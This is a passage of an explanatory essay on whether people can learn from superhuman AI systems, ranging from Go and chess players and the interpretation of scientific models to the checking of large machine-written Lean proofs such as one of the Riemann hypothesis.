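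The researchers suspect that AlphaZero differs from people largely in its priorities. It gives less weight than people do to keeping valuable pieces and protecting the king early, and more to space and active pieces. If so, the grandmasters may have learned to weigh familiar ideas differently, which is useful but a smaller step than learning a concept nobody had.

### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have learned new moves from programs. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone to press on it. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. The program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would choose that move. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes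 David Silver, who led the project, as saying that the idea is now "part of Go knowledge". Silver also says that AlphaGo Zero, during 40 days of training, rediscovered the standard sequences that people play in the corners. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which top players now study.

To measure the effect on human play, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. The program KataGo estimated the chance of winning after each human move and after the move it considered best. Their measure of decision quality was

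100 − (win rate after the program's move − win rate after the human move).

If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's move 52%, the score would be 97. The novelty score was 60 minus the number of the move at which a game's sequence of moves first differed from that of every earlier game in the collection. A game that first differed at move 10 would score 50, so higher scores mean earlier departures.

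The quality of players' decisions changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, the first new move in a game was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.1 points.

*Computers and chess masters* describes two further studies which suggest that AI caused the change, rather than something else such as better training methods. In one, the quality of play began to rise after a free program of this kind became available in early 2017, and had improved by about two percentage points within two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. In the other, a natural experiment, players serving in the South Korean army had no access to such programs and did not improve significantly, while their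 peers outside the army did.

### Did the players understand or memorise?

Professionals could have improved simply by memorising the programs' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of an AlphaGo Zero-like program much more often since 2017, which suggests that players copied at least some moves.

Shin and colleagues tested this explanation. When they excluded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so a player could hardly have memorised the best reply. Yet quality rose for moves 21 to 50 as well as for the opening. It also rose for moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's recommended play, when a memorised sequence would be of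 little use.

These results rule out the simplest kind of memorisation, in which players repeat whole openings. They are weaker evidence against memorisation of smaller patterns. A board can be new as a whole but contain a familiar corner, where a player can use a sequence learned from a program. Programs also show several good moves for each position, and a player who remembered the second-best one would count as differing from KataGo. The researchers examined only the first 60 moves because earlier work had found that most learning from AI occurs in that part of the game, but Go games typically last 150 moves or more.

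The players probably did some of both. Over several years of real games, they have coped with positions the program never showed them, which is the ability a transfer test measures. This is stronger evidence of lasting learning than the AlphaZero study provides. But the game records contain no explanations, so they cannot show how well the players understand why their new moves work.

### Language models as commentators

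If players struggle to work out the reasons themselves, a language model might supply them. *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, by Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), introduced LoGos, a language model that plays Go at about the level of a human professional and discusses the position before choosing a move. Its commentary is less reliable than its play, perhaps because the final stage of training rewarded good moves and accurate win rates, with no separate reward for describing the board accurately. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested a version of LoGos on basic terms such as "atari", a threat to capture stones on the next move. When the researchers changed the board locally, the model did not reliably change its judgement about whether the term applied.

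A similar gap appears in chess. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built QUEEN by connecting a language model to a strong chess network. To improve it, they had the model explain the positions that followed its three most promising moves, combined these explanations into one for the original position, and trained the model on the result. After seven rounds, QUEEN had an estimated rating of 2697, close to the median of 2730 for grandmasters playing fast games online. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, reached 2071. But when Sol rated how well each model's explanations used chess ideas, on a scale from 1 to 5, QUEEN scored 2.76 and Sol scored 3.61. Sol may have benefited from rating its own work, but Bhaskar and colleagues agree that QUEEN is weak here and that errors can carry over from one round of training to the next.

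QUEEN also explains its own choices, which often differ from those of the chess network inside it. In positions with at least five good moves, the two chose differently 54% of the time. A player who wanted to know why the stronger network chose a move would therefore often get reasons for a different move.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested each explanation by turning it into a yes-or-no property of a position, such as "Black has a pawn on d6", and checking it on 24 new positions. The test doesn't rely on a language model's opinion of the explanation. The property should hold in eight positions where a good move had kept its advantage. It should fail in eight that followed a weaker move, and in eight where the good move was played but a later mistake lost the advantage. An explanation's score is the lowest of its success rates on the three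 groups. The pawn on d6 fails this test because the pawn is still there after the mistake.

When the researchers simply asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for explanations, it scored 3.1% on average. Their method, BinProp, has a model propose many properties and keeps those that occur more often in winning positions than in losing ones, across 200,000 examples. This raised Fable 5's score to 29.6%. That is still below the average of about 35% from flipping a coin for each position, because most properties, unlike a coin, tend to give the same answer for similar positions and so fail one of the groups completely.

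Many of the properties that BinProp found were familiar, such as having more material or keeping both bishops. That makes them easy to understand, but it suggests that the method mostly redescribes an engine's choices in terms players already use. Press and Golubev say they measure whether an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it matches the engine's reasoning. Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations to the ordinary ones in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, with a 95% interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference. Even a clear preference would not have shown that they learned anything.

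Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, came closer to testing that. They turned engines' lines into written plans and examined whether people and language models could use them, including when the opponent replied unexpectedly. They found that words are a promising way to convey strategy, but that descriptions made up only of general concepts have limits. However, following a written plan does not test transfer. None of these studies has repeated the AlphaZero experiment with a written explanation in place of the bare lines of play.

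### Fields without a score

In chess, it is reasonable to count agreement with AlphaZero as success, because its record against other players and programs is independent evidence that its moves are good. In a field with no such record, greater agreement could just mean that people had learned the machine's mistakes.

Players can also practise far more easily than most professionals. A Go player can try a new idea against a program right away, see how much each reply hurts their position, and go back to try another move. A doctor who adopts an unfamiliar rule from a diagnostic program may wait years to find out whether it was right, and can't go back and treat the same patient differently. The Go players improved with this kind of practice, so their improvement is weak evidence of how much people would learn from a machine's answers alone.

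Everyone also agrees what it means to win a game, whereas two engineers may disagree about how much extra cost a safer bridge is worth. Even in chess, AlphaZero's best move isn't always the best one for a person, who may be short of time and whose opponent may make mistakes. Schut and colleagues note that grandmasters sometimes choose a slightly weaker move because it is safer, or harder for a human opponent to answer. A scoring system based on perfect play would count such a move as an error, even though it may win more games.

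## Can scientists learn from models that predict or design better than they can?

Go players learned from AI programs mainly by studying their moves. Scientists can also look inside a program. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described an ambitious version of this idea, known as microscope AI, in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, his interpretation of conversations with Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI. The proposal is to train a network to predict some body of data and use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned. People, rather than the network, then act on that knowledge. Hubinger gives the example of Google Translate. Instead of translations, a microscope would give users the knowledge of languages that the network acquired in training.

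### What microscope AI assumes

Olah's motive was partly safety. Many researchers expected advanced AI systems to be agents, which pursue goals by taking actions, and Olah saw microscopes as a less dangerous alternative. The proposal assumes that a network must learn something general about the data to predict it well, that people can extract this knowledge in a form they understand, and that the knowledge is useful enough to make up for not having an agent. For safety, researchers would also have to confirm that the network only models the world and does no planning of its own. This may be hard to confirm, because a network that can predict which action would best achieve a goal is already doing a large part of planning.

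Olah agreed that microscopes would probably lose out to agents in practice, because people can't study a network's internals every time a robot moves its hand. The time this takes matters less in science, where researchers may spend years on one question and want the knowledge for its own sake.

A bigger problem for science is that the models scientists could learn the most from may be the hardest to interpret. Olah found that networks became easier to interpret as they improved, and guessed that weak networks rely on muddled versions of the concepts they need. But Olah expected this trend to end around human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become "quite alien".

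Other critics doubt the whole approach. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* compares large networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't try to predict by tracing every molecule. This is a good argument against trying to explain every part of a network. But meteorologists still understand a lot about fronts and storms, and a scientist may need only one useful regularity from a network. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 critique, objects that interpretability mostly explains things after the fact. The best answer would be a case in which people learned something new by studying a model, then confirmed it with a test that didn't depend on the model.

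### A theorem about knots

One such case comes from knot theory, where a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however the loop bends. Some invariants come from algebra, such as the signature σ, which is a whole number. Others, such as certain lengths and volumes, come from the natural "hyperbolic" geometry of the space around most knots. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) looked for a connection between the two kinds in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*.

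They trained a small network to predict a knot's signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of new knots, compared with a baseline of 25%, so there was almost certainly some relationship to find. To see which measurements mattered, the researchers used attribution, which estimates how much each input influences a network's output. They gave each measurement xᵢ the score

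rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|,

where L is the network's error. A high score means that a small change in the measurement would change the error a lot.

Three numbers stood out. They describe the shape of a doughnut-like surface around the knot, and consist of a real number λ and the two parts of a complex number μ = a + bi. A second network that received only these three numbers did about as well as the first. The mathematicians then considered what the numbers meant geometrically and combined them into a single new quantity, the natural slope:

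slope = Re(λ/μ) = λa/(a² + b²)

Suppose someone starts on a loop that goes the short way around the doughnut, leaves it at a right angle, and walks straight until they reach it again. They will have gone once around the long way, minus some multiple of the short way, and that multiple is the slope. The signature turned out to be roughly half the slope. A linear formula using only the slope predicted the signature correctly 78% of the time, so it captured everything the network had found.

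The first conjecture was that |2σ − slope| is always less than c₁ × volume + c₂, for some constants c₁ and c₂. It held in several large collections of knots. The mathematicians then generated about 36,000 knots of a special kind to test it, and some of them broke the rule. They eventually proved a revised version:

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

Here c is a constant and r, the injectivity radius, measures roughly how narrow the surrounding space becomes.

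The mathematicians gained a proof, a geometric picture and consequences for other problems about knots, and they no longer needed the network. The proof is valid whether or not the attribution scores faithfully explained the network's predictions, though poor scores would have wasted the mathematicians' time.

Davis (2021) argues in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* that the network deserves little of the credit. Davis counts only two of the project's eleven steps to which machine learning contributed, and argues that conventional statistics would probably have found the same three measurements. That seems right for a relationship among so few numbers. It suggests that mathematicians were capable of finding the connection but missed it because nobody had looked for it in this way.

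Davis concedes that the objection doesn't apply to the paper's second result, on symmetry. For this result, the network had to predict a short polynomial from a graph with up to 362,880 nodes. Attribution showed that one type of edge mattered more than the mathematicians had expected, which led them to a way of splitting the graph in two and then to a proven formula for the polynomial. People could hardly have spotted this pattern by eye. But the researchers had designed the network around what they already knew about the problem. When they also changed its input on mathematical grounds, its accuracy rose from 63–98%, depending on the coefficient, to 95.6–99%.

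### From networks to equations

In the knot project, people worked out the formula. Symbolic regression automates that step by searching for an equation that fits the data. King traces the method to BACON, a program from the 1970s and 1980s that looked for ratios and products that stay constant. For example, Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and its orbit takes 1.881 years. The cube of 1.524 and the square of 1.881 are both about 3.54. For Jupiter, the same two calculations both give about 141. A program that tries enough combinations will find that the period squared divided by the distance cubed is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law.

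Modern programs search far more formulas and favour short ones that fit well, but the search quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of variables grows. In 2020 Miles Cranmer and colleagues proposed training a neural network and then fitting equations to its parts. One part calculates how each object affects another, and a second combines these effects. Each part has few inputs, so finding a formula for it is much easier. The researchers recovered known force laws from simulated particles. From a dark matter simulation, they also obtained a new formula that estimates how concentrated the matter is from the masses of nearby structures. The formula did better than the original network on data unlike the training data.

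In 2022, Pablo Lemos and colleagues applied this method to 30 years of data on the real solar system. They recovered Newton's law of gravitation and the masses of the planets and moons. However, they had built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the network and assumed that physics is the same in every place and direction, so the network had to learn only the force law and the masses.

Without that help, a network can predict orbits just as well but not contain such a law. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on tens of millions of simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces, its results were nonsense and implied different laws of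 gravity depending on which data the researchers examined. The transformer had apparently learned a patchwork of rules of thumb.

So accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network contains a law worth extracting. Symbolic regression will return a formula either way, so researchers need to check that they get the same one from different samples and that it works on new kinds of data. Even a correct formula may still need explaining. Astronomers can calculate with the dark matter formula, but they still have to work out why it holds.

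### Teaching eye doctors a new skill

The knot researchers could prove their conjecture, but in medicine people have to test such ideas on patients. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues did this in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023) with the differences between men's and women's retinas that earlier networks had detected.

They trained their own network to tell the sexes apart and used heat maps of the photographs to come up with 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Nine were statistically significant in a separate set of photographs, and five of those held up in another new set. In men's eyes, the network of blood vessels was longer, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker. Nine of the 14 ideas failed, though all had looked plausible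 to researchers studying the heat maps.

The researchers then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 people with no expertise. After it, their scores were 2.63 standard deviations higher, a very large effect. That figure measures the gain relative to the variation in people's scores, not how often the ophthalmologists were right. Some of the gain may have come from practising the task. But the ophthalmologists had presumably seen thousands of retinas in their careers without learning this skill, so most of the gain probably came from the training.

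The ophthalmologists learned to notice differences in familiar features such as blood vessels and brightness, but not why the sexes differ in these ways. The researchers confirmed the five features by measuring eyes, so it's also unclear how much the network relied on them. Other networks may use other cues. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that the region around the fovea, the point of sharpest vision, was important to the network that Korot and colleagues trained, while a network by Munk and colleagues relied more on the optic disc. A real difference between eyes is still worth knowing for a doctor, whether or not a particular network uses it.

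Doctors rarely need a photograph to find out a patient's sex, so the study was a demonstration. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) suggests that the same approach could reveal signs of disease. Delavari and colleagues (2025) moved in that direction by asking whether diabetic eye disease looks different in men and women. They used 2,967 photographs from groups matched for age, ethnicity and disease severity.

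### Designs that nobody would have drawn

A program can also give people a design that works, and they then have to find out why. *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), by Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, presents such designs for gravitational-wave detectors. An existing detector such as LIGO splits a laser beam, sends the halves down two long arms and recombines them. A passing gravitational wave changes the lengths of the arms by much less than the width of a proton, which slightly alters the recombined light.

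The researchers gave their program a large, flexible arrangement of lasers, mirrors and other parts. It simulated how sensitive the arrangement would be, adjusted the settings to improve it, and repeated this many times. They then simplified the best results. In simulations, some designs could observe up to 50 times the volume of space covered by the best earlier designs for future detectors. The program simulated each part using ordinary physics, which people understand, but it was hard to understand why a particular combination worked so well.

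Physicists have explained some of this. Anil Ananthaswamy reported in *Quanta Magazine* in 2025 that Adhikari found the program's early designs incomprehensible and "just a mess". After months of work, the team understood that one design sent light around an extra three-kilometre-long ring before it reached the sensor. The ring reduces noise from quantum effects using a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. According to Adhikari, the ring could have made LIGO 10% to 15% more sensitive if LIGO's designers had known about it. The researchers have published 50 designs so that others can help explain them, but the designs still need to be built and tested.

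A smaller design from Krenn's group has gone from discovery to a working experiment. A program found an unexpectedly simple way to entangle two particles of light that had never met. Krenn at first thought it must be wrong, but the group worked out that the design used an idea from another part of quantum optics and confirmed mathematically that it should work. A team in China then built it. Both designs looked strange because each used a known idea in an unfamiliar place.

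Engineers have made less progress in explaining AI-designed radio chips. These chips guide high-frequency signals through tiny metal structures, which engineers usually build from standard shapes. In 2024 a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University divided the area into small squares, each either metal or empty. A grid of only 16 by 16 allows 2²⁵⁶ patterns, a number with 78 digits. The team trained a network to predict quickly how any pattern would affect a signal, then used it to search for patterns with the desired effect. The resulting patterns looked like random blotches. Sengupta said that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better", and that human designers still have to correct the program's mistakes.

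The equations behind these chips are more than a century old, and engineers can check a pattern by simulating it in full or by making and measuring it. But they have not published a general rule that would let someone draw such a pattern by hand or predict, without running a simulation, what would happen if one square changed. There may be no short explanation if a pattern's effect depends on hundreds of squares at once.

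### What biological models have taught so far

Biologists are more likely than radio engineers to find something new inside a model, because they know much less about their subject. Many of their attempts use foundation models, which learn from very large datasets and can then serve many purposes.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, is among the most detailed examples. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied Pleiades, a model of DNA and the chemical marks on it. Another company, Prima Mente, had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in blood. Goodfire's researchers expected the chemical marks to matter most. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found instead that most of the detection depended on nine of the model's internal features, all closely related to fragment length.

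They then built a simple formula that didn't need Pleiades. It used 11 measurements of fragment length in different regions of DNA, selected from 2,478 because they were consistently informative. On a separate group of 25 people, the formula had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a similar formula based on the chemical marks. The fragment-length formula did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it wasn't just picking up any brain damage.

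The evidence doesn't yet support Goodfire's claim, on its *Life Sciences* page, that this is "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. With so few people, the 95% intervals for the two AUCs are wide and overlap (0.56 to 0.95 for the first and 0.29 to 0.79 for the second), so the difference could be due to chance. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease, and that no laboratory experiment has tested the link. Studies of larger groups were under way when the company published its results.

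Other projects have produced many more hypotheses than anyone could easily test. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) maps 96,892 connections between features inside models of gene activity and presents 29,864 of them as novel candidate discoveries. It counts a connection as novel if the two biological functions involved share fewer than three genes in reference databases, but a mistaken connection would often meet that definition too. The paper also finds that connections from DNA repair to cell division always run from earlier layers to later ones, and takes this as a sign that the model has learned the order of events in a cell. However, a change in one layer can only affect later layers, so any connection from cell division to DNA repair would also run from an earlier layer to a later one.

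A method is easier to check on biology that people already know. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) extracts a compact algorithm for blood cell development from a model called scGPT, and reports that the algorithm is competitive with existing methods. Elana Simon and James Zou used sparse autoencoders to study a protein model and found a feature that responded to a known pattern in proteins. The feature also responded to a protein that one major database had not labelled as having the pattern, and another database confirmed that the protein has it. This is a small correction to the records, and it didn't require a new experiment.

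Researchers may also report mostly their successes. *Position* (2026) argues that work on genome models relies too heavily on anecdotes. One of its examples describes a paper that highlights a known DNA pattern in three sequences and mentions no sequence in which the method failed. A reader can't tell from three successes whether the method works 90% of the time or 10%.

The clearest laboratory success used smaller, specialised models, in a study that Felix Wong and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They tested 39,312 compounds for their effects on bacteria and human cells, trained neural networks on the results, and used the networks to predict the effects of about 12 million more compounds. For the most promising ones, they identified which part of the molecule accounted for the prediction. They then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that these parts did help to pick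 out antibiotics. One group of related compounds worked against drug-resistant bacteria and reduced infections in mice. Chemists therefore learned which structures to look for in other molecules, although they needed separate experiments to investigate how the compounds kill bacteria.

A successful prediction alone can teach scientists less than a study of what the model has learned. In October 2025, researchers at Google and Yale reported that a model of cells had predicted that the drug silmitasertib would make some tumours more visible to the immune system under certain conditions. Experiments on human cells supported the prediction. But the researchers got it from the model's output, not from studying what the model had learned, so biologists gained a new fact that they still had to explain.

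Even a convincing explanation can be wrong. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* describes how doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs for irregular heartbeats. The doctors had a sensible biological reason to expect the drugs to save lives, but trials showed that the drugs increased deaths. An explanation from inside a model needs the same kind of test before doctors rely on it.

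### Replacing one mystery with another

An article in The Transmitter complains that neuroscientists, who couldn't understand the brain, now can't understand their models of it either. Some have trained one network to interpret another. The article argues that a good theory compresses many observations into something small enough for a person to think with, and that AI models don't have to do this.

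The complaint is weakest where people already know the underlying laws. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable. GNoME approximates the laws of quantum chemistry, which scientists understand but need a great deal of computation to apply. The network in the radio chip project also replaced a slow calculation. Neither system deprived people of an explanation they would otherwise have had.

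For a brain or a disease, there may be no known laws to rely on, but a model is still much easier to study than the thing it models. Researchers can read every number in the model, run it repeatedly on exactly the same input and change one part at a time, none of which they can do with a living brain. Their findings are about the model, however, so they have to check them against the brain. The retinal researchers did this by measuring new eyes, and most of their ideas turned out to be wrong.

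Some physicists are less concerned about explanations. In Malone's *AI's black box problem* (2026), the theoretical physicist David Sutherland says that being able to reproduce a result matters more than being able to interpret the model behind it. This approach worked well in the search for the Higgs boson, where machine learning helped pick out rare signals. Without it, some measurements would have needed more than twice as much data. But physicists already had a theory of the Higgs boson and knew what they were looking for.

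In newer searches at the Large Hadron Collider, which have no such target, a network learns what ordinary particle collisions look like and flags unusual ones. One such search, reported in 2024, found no result that existing theory couldn't explain. If a later search finds one, physicists could confirm it by repeating the experiment, but they would still need a new theory to explain it.

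## Can people trust a proof that nobody has understood?

Mathematicians have traditionally confirmed a surprising result by reading its proof, but in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that nobody could read in full. It established the four colour theorem, which says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two regions that share a border have the same colour.

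Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. Working largely by hand, they showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of regions. A computer then showed that the map can't contain any of them. If it did, one could shrink the arrangement, colour the smaller map with four colours, and turn that colouring into a four-colouring of the original map. So no map needs five colours. The computer ran for about 1,200 hours, and nobody could repeat its work by hand.

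### Is a computer proof an experiment?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the four-color theorem meant changing the idea of a proof. Ordinary proofs are surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check the whole argument. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this proof. People believed it because they had reason to think that the machine and its program were reliable. Tymoczko considered that reason empirical, so in his view the theorem rested partly on something like an experiment.

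Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary and brilliant Martian mathematician. Simon first publishes ordinary proofs, then announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to check. The other Martians trust him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, but that people have better evidence for trusting computers.

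Paul Teller replied in 1980 that being surveyable isn't part of what makes an argument a proof. Surveying, he said, is how people check whether an argument is a proof, and a computer gives them another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that year that ordinary proofs depend on experience too, since anyone who multiplies two large numbers on paper relies on believing they made no mistake. These replies make the computer look less revolutionary, but they don't settle how strong the evidence from a particular computer is.

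This question became a practical problem in 1998, when Thomas Hales, with help from Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture is that no way of packing equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space, the share that a grocer's pyramid of oranges fills. The proof consisted of about 250 pages and three gigabytes of programs and data. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations.

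Hales responded by leading a project to write a formal proof, which ended in 2014. It took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). The four colour theorem had received a formal proof in 2005. Both original proofs relied on programs written for a single problem, while the formal versions rely on general-purpose proof assistants that mathematicians had also tested on many unrelated theorems.

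A formal proof can also settle doubts before anyone fully understands the argument. In 2020, the Fields Medalist Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem he still had small doubts about. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, making only minor corrections.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type, which is roughly a kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "P implies Q" is a function f that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If p is a proof of P, then f(p) is a proof of Q, and the kernel confirms this by checking that p has the type f accepts. It checks every part of a proof in this way, replacing terms with their definitions where necessary, until it reaches the basic rules and axioms.

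Most mathematics in Lean uses only three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians choose an element from any collection that isn't empty. The third makes equivalent objects equal in the new collection formed by grouping them together. Authors can also use the keyword "sorry" to leave a gap in a proof and fill it later. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and any such gap appears in that list.

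A person or an AI system usually writes a Lean proof as short instructions, which other parts of Lean expand into a full proof for the kernel to check. Those parts may have faults, and the author may be careless or dishonest, but this does no harm if the kernel rejects every invalid proof. So a reader needs to trust only the kernel and the statement, including its definitions and axioms.

If the axioms contradicted one another, every statement would have a proof. *Lean4Lean* (2024) cites a proof by Mario Carneiro that Lean's logic is consistent if a version of standard set theory is. Hales describes an older result of the same kind, which needs the extra assumption that certain enormous sets exist. Someone who accepts the set theory behind these results has no additional reason to worry about the axioms.

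### Seventeen million lines and no paper

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part ½, which would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

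On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are closely related to the zeta function. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no paper that sets out the argument.

The note describes the proof as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's proof of an analogue of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. Stepanov's method counts solutions using a function that is zero many times over at each of them. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros. Alpöge thought of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and guided the search towards a similar situation for the full problem. This led the two of them to consider imitating repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", which carry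 highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X.

Readers of the code have worked out the general plan. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (nasqret, 2026) divides it into three stages.

1. Number theory gives an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes, which holds throughout ranges of arbitrarily large numbers.
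2. A zero with real part greater than ½ would conflict with that limit, so there are none.
3. The relevant zeros are symmetric about the line with real part ½. Since none lie to the right of it, none lie to the left.

Almost all the difficulty is in the first stage. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he has little mastery of some of the theory involved. So even one of the proof's two discoverers did not yet fully understand it when he released it.

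Alpöge could have had Claude produce a written version, but he thought it wrong to publish an enormous, unreadable one. He generated one for his own amusement, and it passed 250,000 pages. It was very wordy. Its first theorem, for example, began with the statement that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½. We can therefore infer little from its length about how long a good account would be.

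At ten seconds a line, reading 17 million lines would take about 47,000 hours, or 24 working years. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that volunteers found the final argument needs only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, including much established theory that Lean's library had lacked. Only one of more than 175,000 files contained any comments. When the volunteers tried to delete unused code automatically, they could remove at most about 8%, and the shortened version never compiled.

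Rewriting worked much better. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in two editions, one of about 76,000 lines and one of about 300,000 that is easier to read. At the same speed, reading them full-time would take about five weeks and five months respectively. Using the original's ratio of pages to lines, Jay estimates that the shorter edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages. This is very rough, since a line of compressed code may contain much more mathematics. But the original was clearly far longer than necessary, so its length was poor evidence that people could not understand the ideas.

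### Four checks

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions on the blog Xena that people should ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Is the formal statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? And could it be exploiting a bug in the kernel? The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within about a day. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

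People have to check the statement themselves. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People can discover a mistake like this because the statement has no valid proof. Accidentally making a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For instance, if a theorem's assumptions can never all hold, the theorem is true but people learn nothing from it.

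For the Riemann hypothesis, this check was fairly simple because experts had already written and examined the statement in Mathlib. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the statement, which is that if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s other than 1, −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value there.

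The statements about L-functions needed more care because they came with the release. They concern only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows that some L-functions also have zeros with real part exactly 0, so changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would have made the general statement false.

Other theorems are much harder to state. The AI company Axiom has published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the 26 exceptional cases, and he thought the best evidence that the statement was right was Axiom's success in proving it. The proof is reasonable evidence that no group is missing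 from the list, because a missing group would make the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence that no definition is too broad.

Compiling the code mainly takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to comment until the company lent him one with 500 gigabytes of memory. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files of Alpöge's proof without errors on the day it was released. The theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, so there were no hidden gaps.

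The third check is necessary because code can make a theorem look like something else, for example by changing what a symbol means. According to pengowray's *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the code for the Riemann hypothesis puts its whole claim in two short files, but those files draw on more than 175,000 others. Lean's reference manual recommends a tool called Comparator. Someone first writes the intended statement in a separate file that they trust. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, exports it in full as plain data, and checks that it proves exactly that statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, the trusted file used only Mathlib, and both Comparator and a second, independent tool found that the statements matched.

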